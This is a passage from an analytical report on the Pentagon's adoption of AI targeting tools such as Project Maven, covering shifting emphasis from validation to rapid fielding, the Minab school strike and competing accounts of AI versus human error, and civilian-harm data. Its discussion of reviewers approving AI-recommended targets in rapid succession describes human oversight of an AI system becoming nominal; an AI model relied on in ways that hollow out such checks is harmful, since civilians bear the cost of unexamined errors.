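Recruitment was harder to fix. Stanley said the Pentagon could not persuade young specialists that wearing a blue badge was "cool" when people with green badges did exactly the same work. In US intelligence agencies, blue badges generally mark government employees and green badges mark contractors. Stanley wanted new incentives, because "the mission only goes so far". Groen had instead described a shortage of people who understood war well enough to explain their decisions to engineers. The two diagnoses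 are compatible, but the remedies differ. Better pay and careers would help keep engineers, while Groen's problem requires time from experienced officers. Stanley's career and Martell's later job at Lockheed Martin show how easily senior people move between the Pentagon and its suppliers.

### From checking AI to fielding it

Neither Signal's 2023 article on Martell nor its 2026 article on Stanley includes an outside critic, but the emphasis changed a great deal between them. Martell feared that people would use AI without checking it, while Stanley feared that the Pentagon still had too far to go in adopting it. In the 2023 article, validation is a condition for any use of generative AI. The 2026 article does not discuss how the Pentagon tests its models.

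Two talks by different people are weak evidence of a change in the magazine, and Signal also ran *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*, a story on the thorough testing of AI systems. The change does, however, match the Pentagon's own direction. In March 2026 Stanley told another conference that the department was moving from "strategic enablement" to delivery and wanted to get AI to troops as fast as possible, according to GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026).

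Some validation work continued outside the CDAO. MeriTalk (2025) reported that by May 2025 the NGA had used formal criteria to accredit two AI models for analyzing imagery. One of them belonged to NGA Maven, so the agency was evaluating its own model. The NGA also says it is improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance, but its public summary gives no error rates.

### The Minab school and human approval

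On the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Signal's article on Stanley's talk discusses the campaign's targeting but does not mention the school.

Early findings pointed to bad data. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied, according to a New York Times report that Futurism summarized. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but investigators found that the note went unheeded and that military systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder relayed. Martell had described similar problems with data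 that was out of date or did not reach the people who needed it. Major General Robert Kinney of the Defense Intelligence Agency sat beside Stanley at the summit. In Signal's account, Kinney talked about connecting older data sets to AI models but not about how accurate those data sets were.

Accounts of AI's role conflict. Officials told the New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigation found about software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blamed people working with old information. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) says Bloomberg's investigation, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review, listed overreliance on AI, staff cuts and old satellite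 images among the causes. The headline overstates this, since the Pentagon had published no such conclusion. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

"Human error" and "AI error" may overlap here. If software recommends a site from old data and a reviewer checks it against the same data, the reviewer will probably approve it. The reviewer is then formally responsible but has added no independent check. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Stanley took the opposite view, testifying that Maven's tools "amplify human judgment".

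The disagreement is partly about time. The NGA's director said in 2025 that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour. In a cell of 20 people, each person would have to make one decision every 72 seconds. Manson's book on Maven quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, adds that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. The models have improved since, but a reviewer who learns to expect correct answers may check them less carefully.

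### Does better targeting reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of Maven argue that better detection saves civilians. In 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team claimed that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Nobody can test that claim, but it is plausible that software would sometimes notice a person whom a tired analyst missed.

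Noticing more can also lead to more attacks. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader in Syria. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men. A third, a farm laborer named Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It later opened a second review but never released the results.

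Shabibi's companion analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. US strikes and civilian deaths both rose there after Maven arrived, but Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that policy changes contributed to the increase. The Somali figures therefore cast doubt on the promise of fewer deaths, but they do not prove that Maven caused more.

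Accuracy per strike would not settle the question either, because faster targeting makes more strikes possible. If the share of strikes that hit the wrong target fell by half while the number of strikes rose tenfold, the military would hit five times as many wrong targets. Judging Maven's effect on civilians requires the number of strikes, the error rate and the harm from each error. Stanley gave the summit the number of targets, but not the error rate or the harm from each error.
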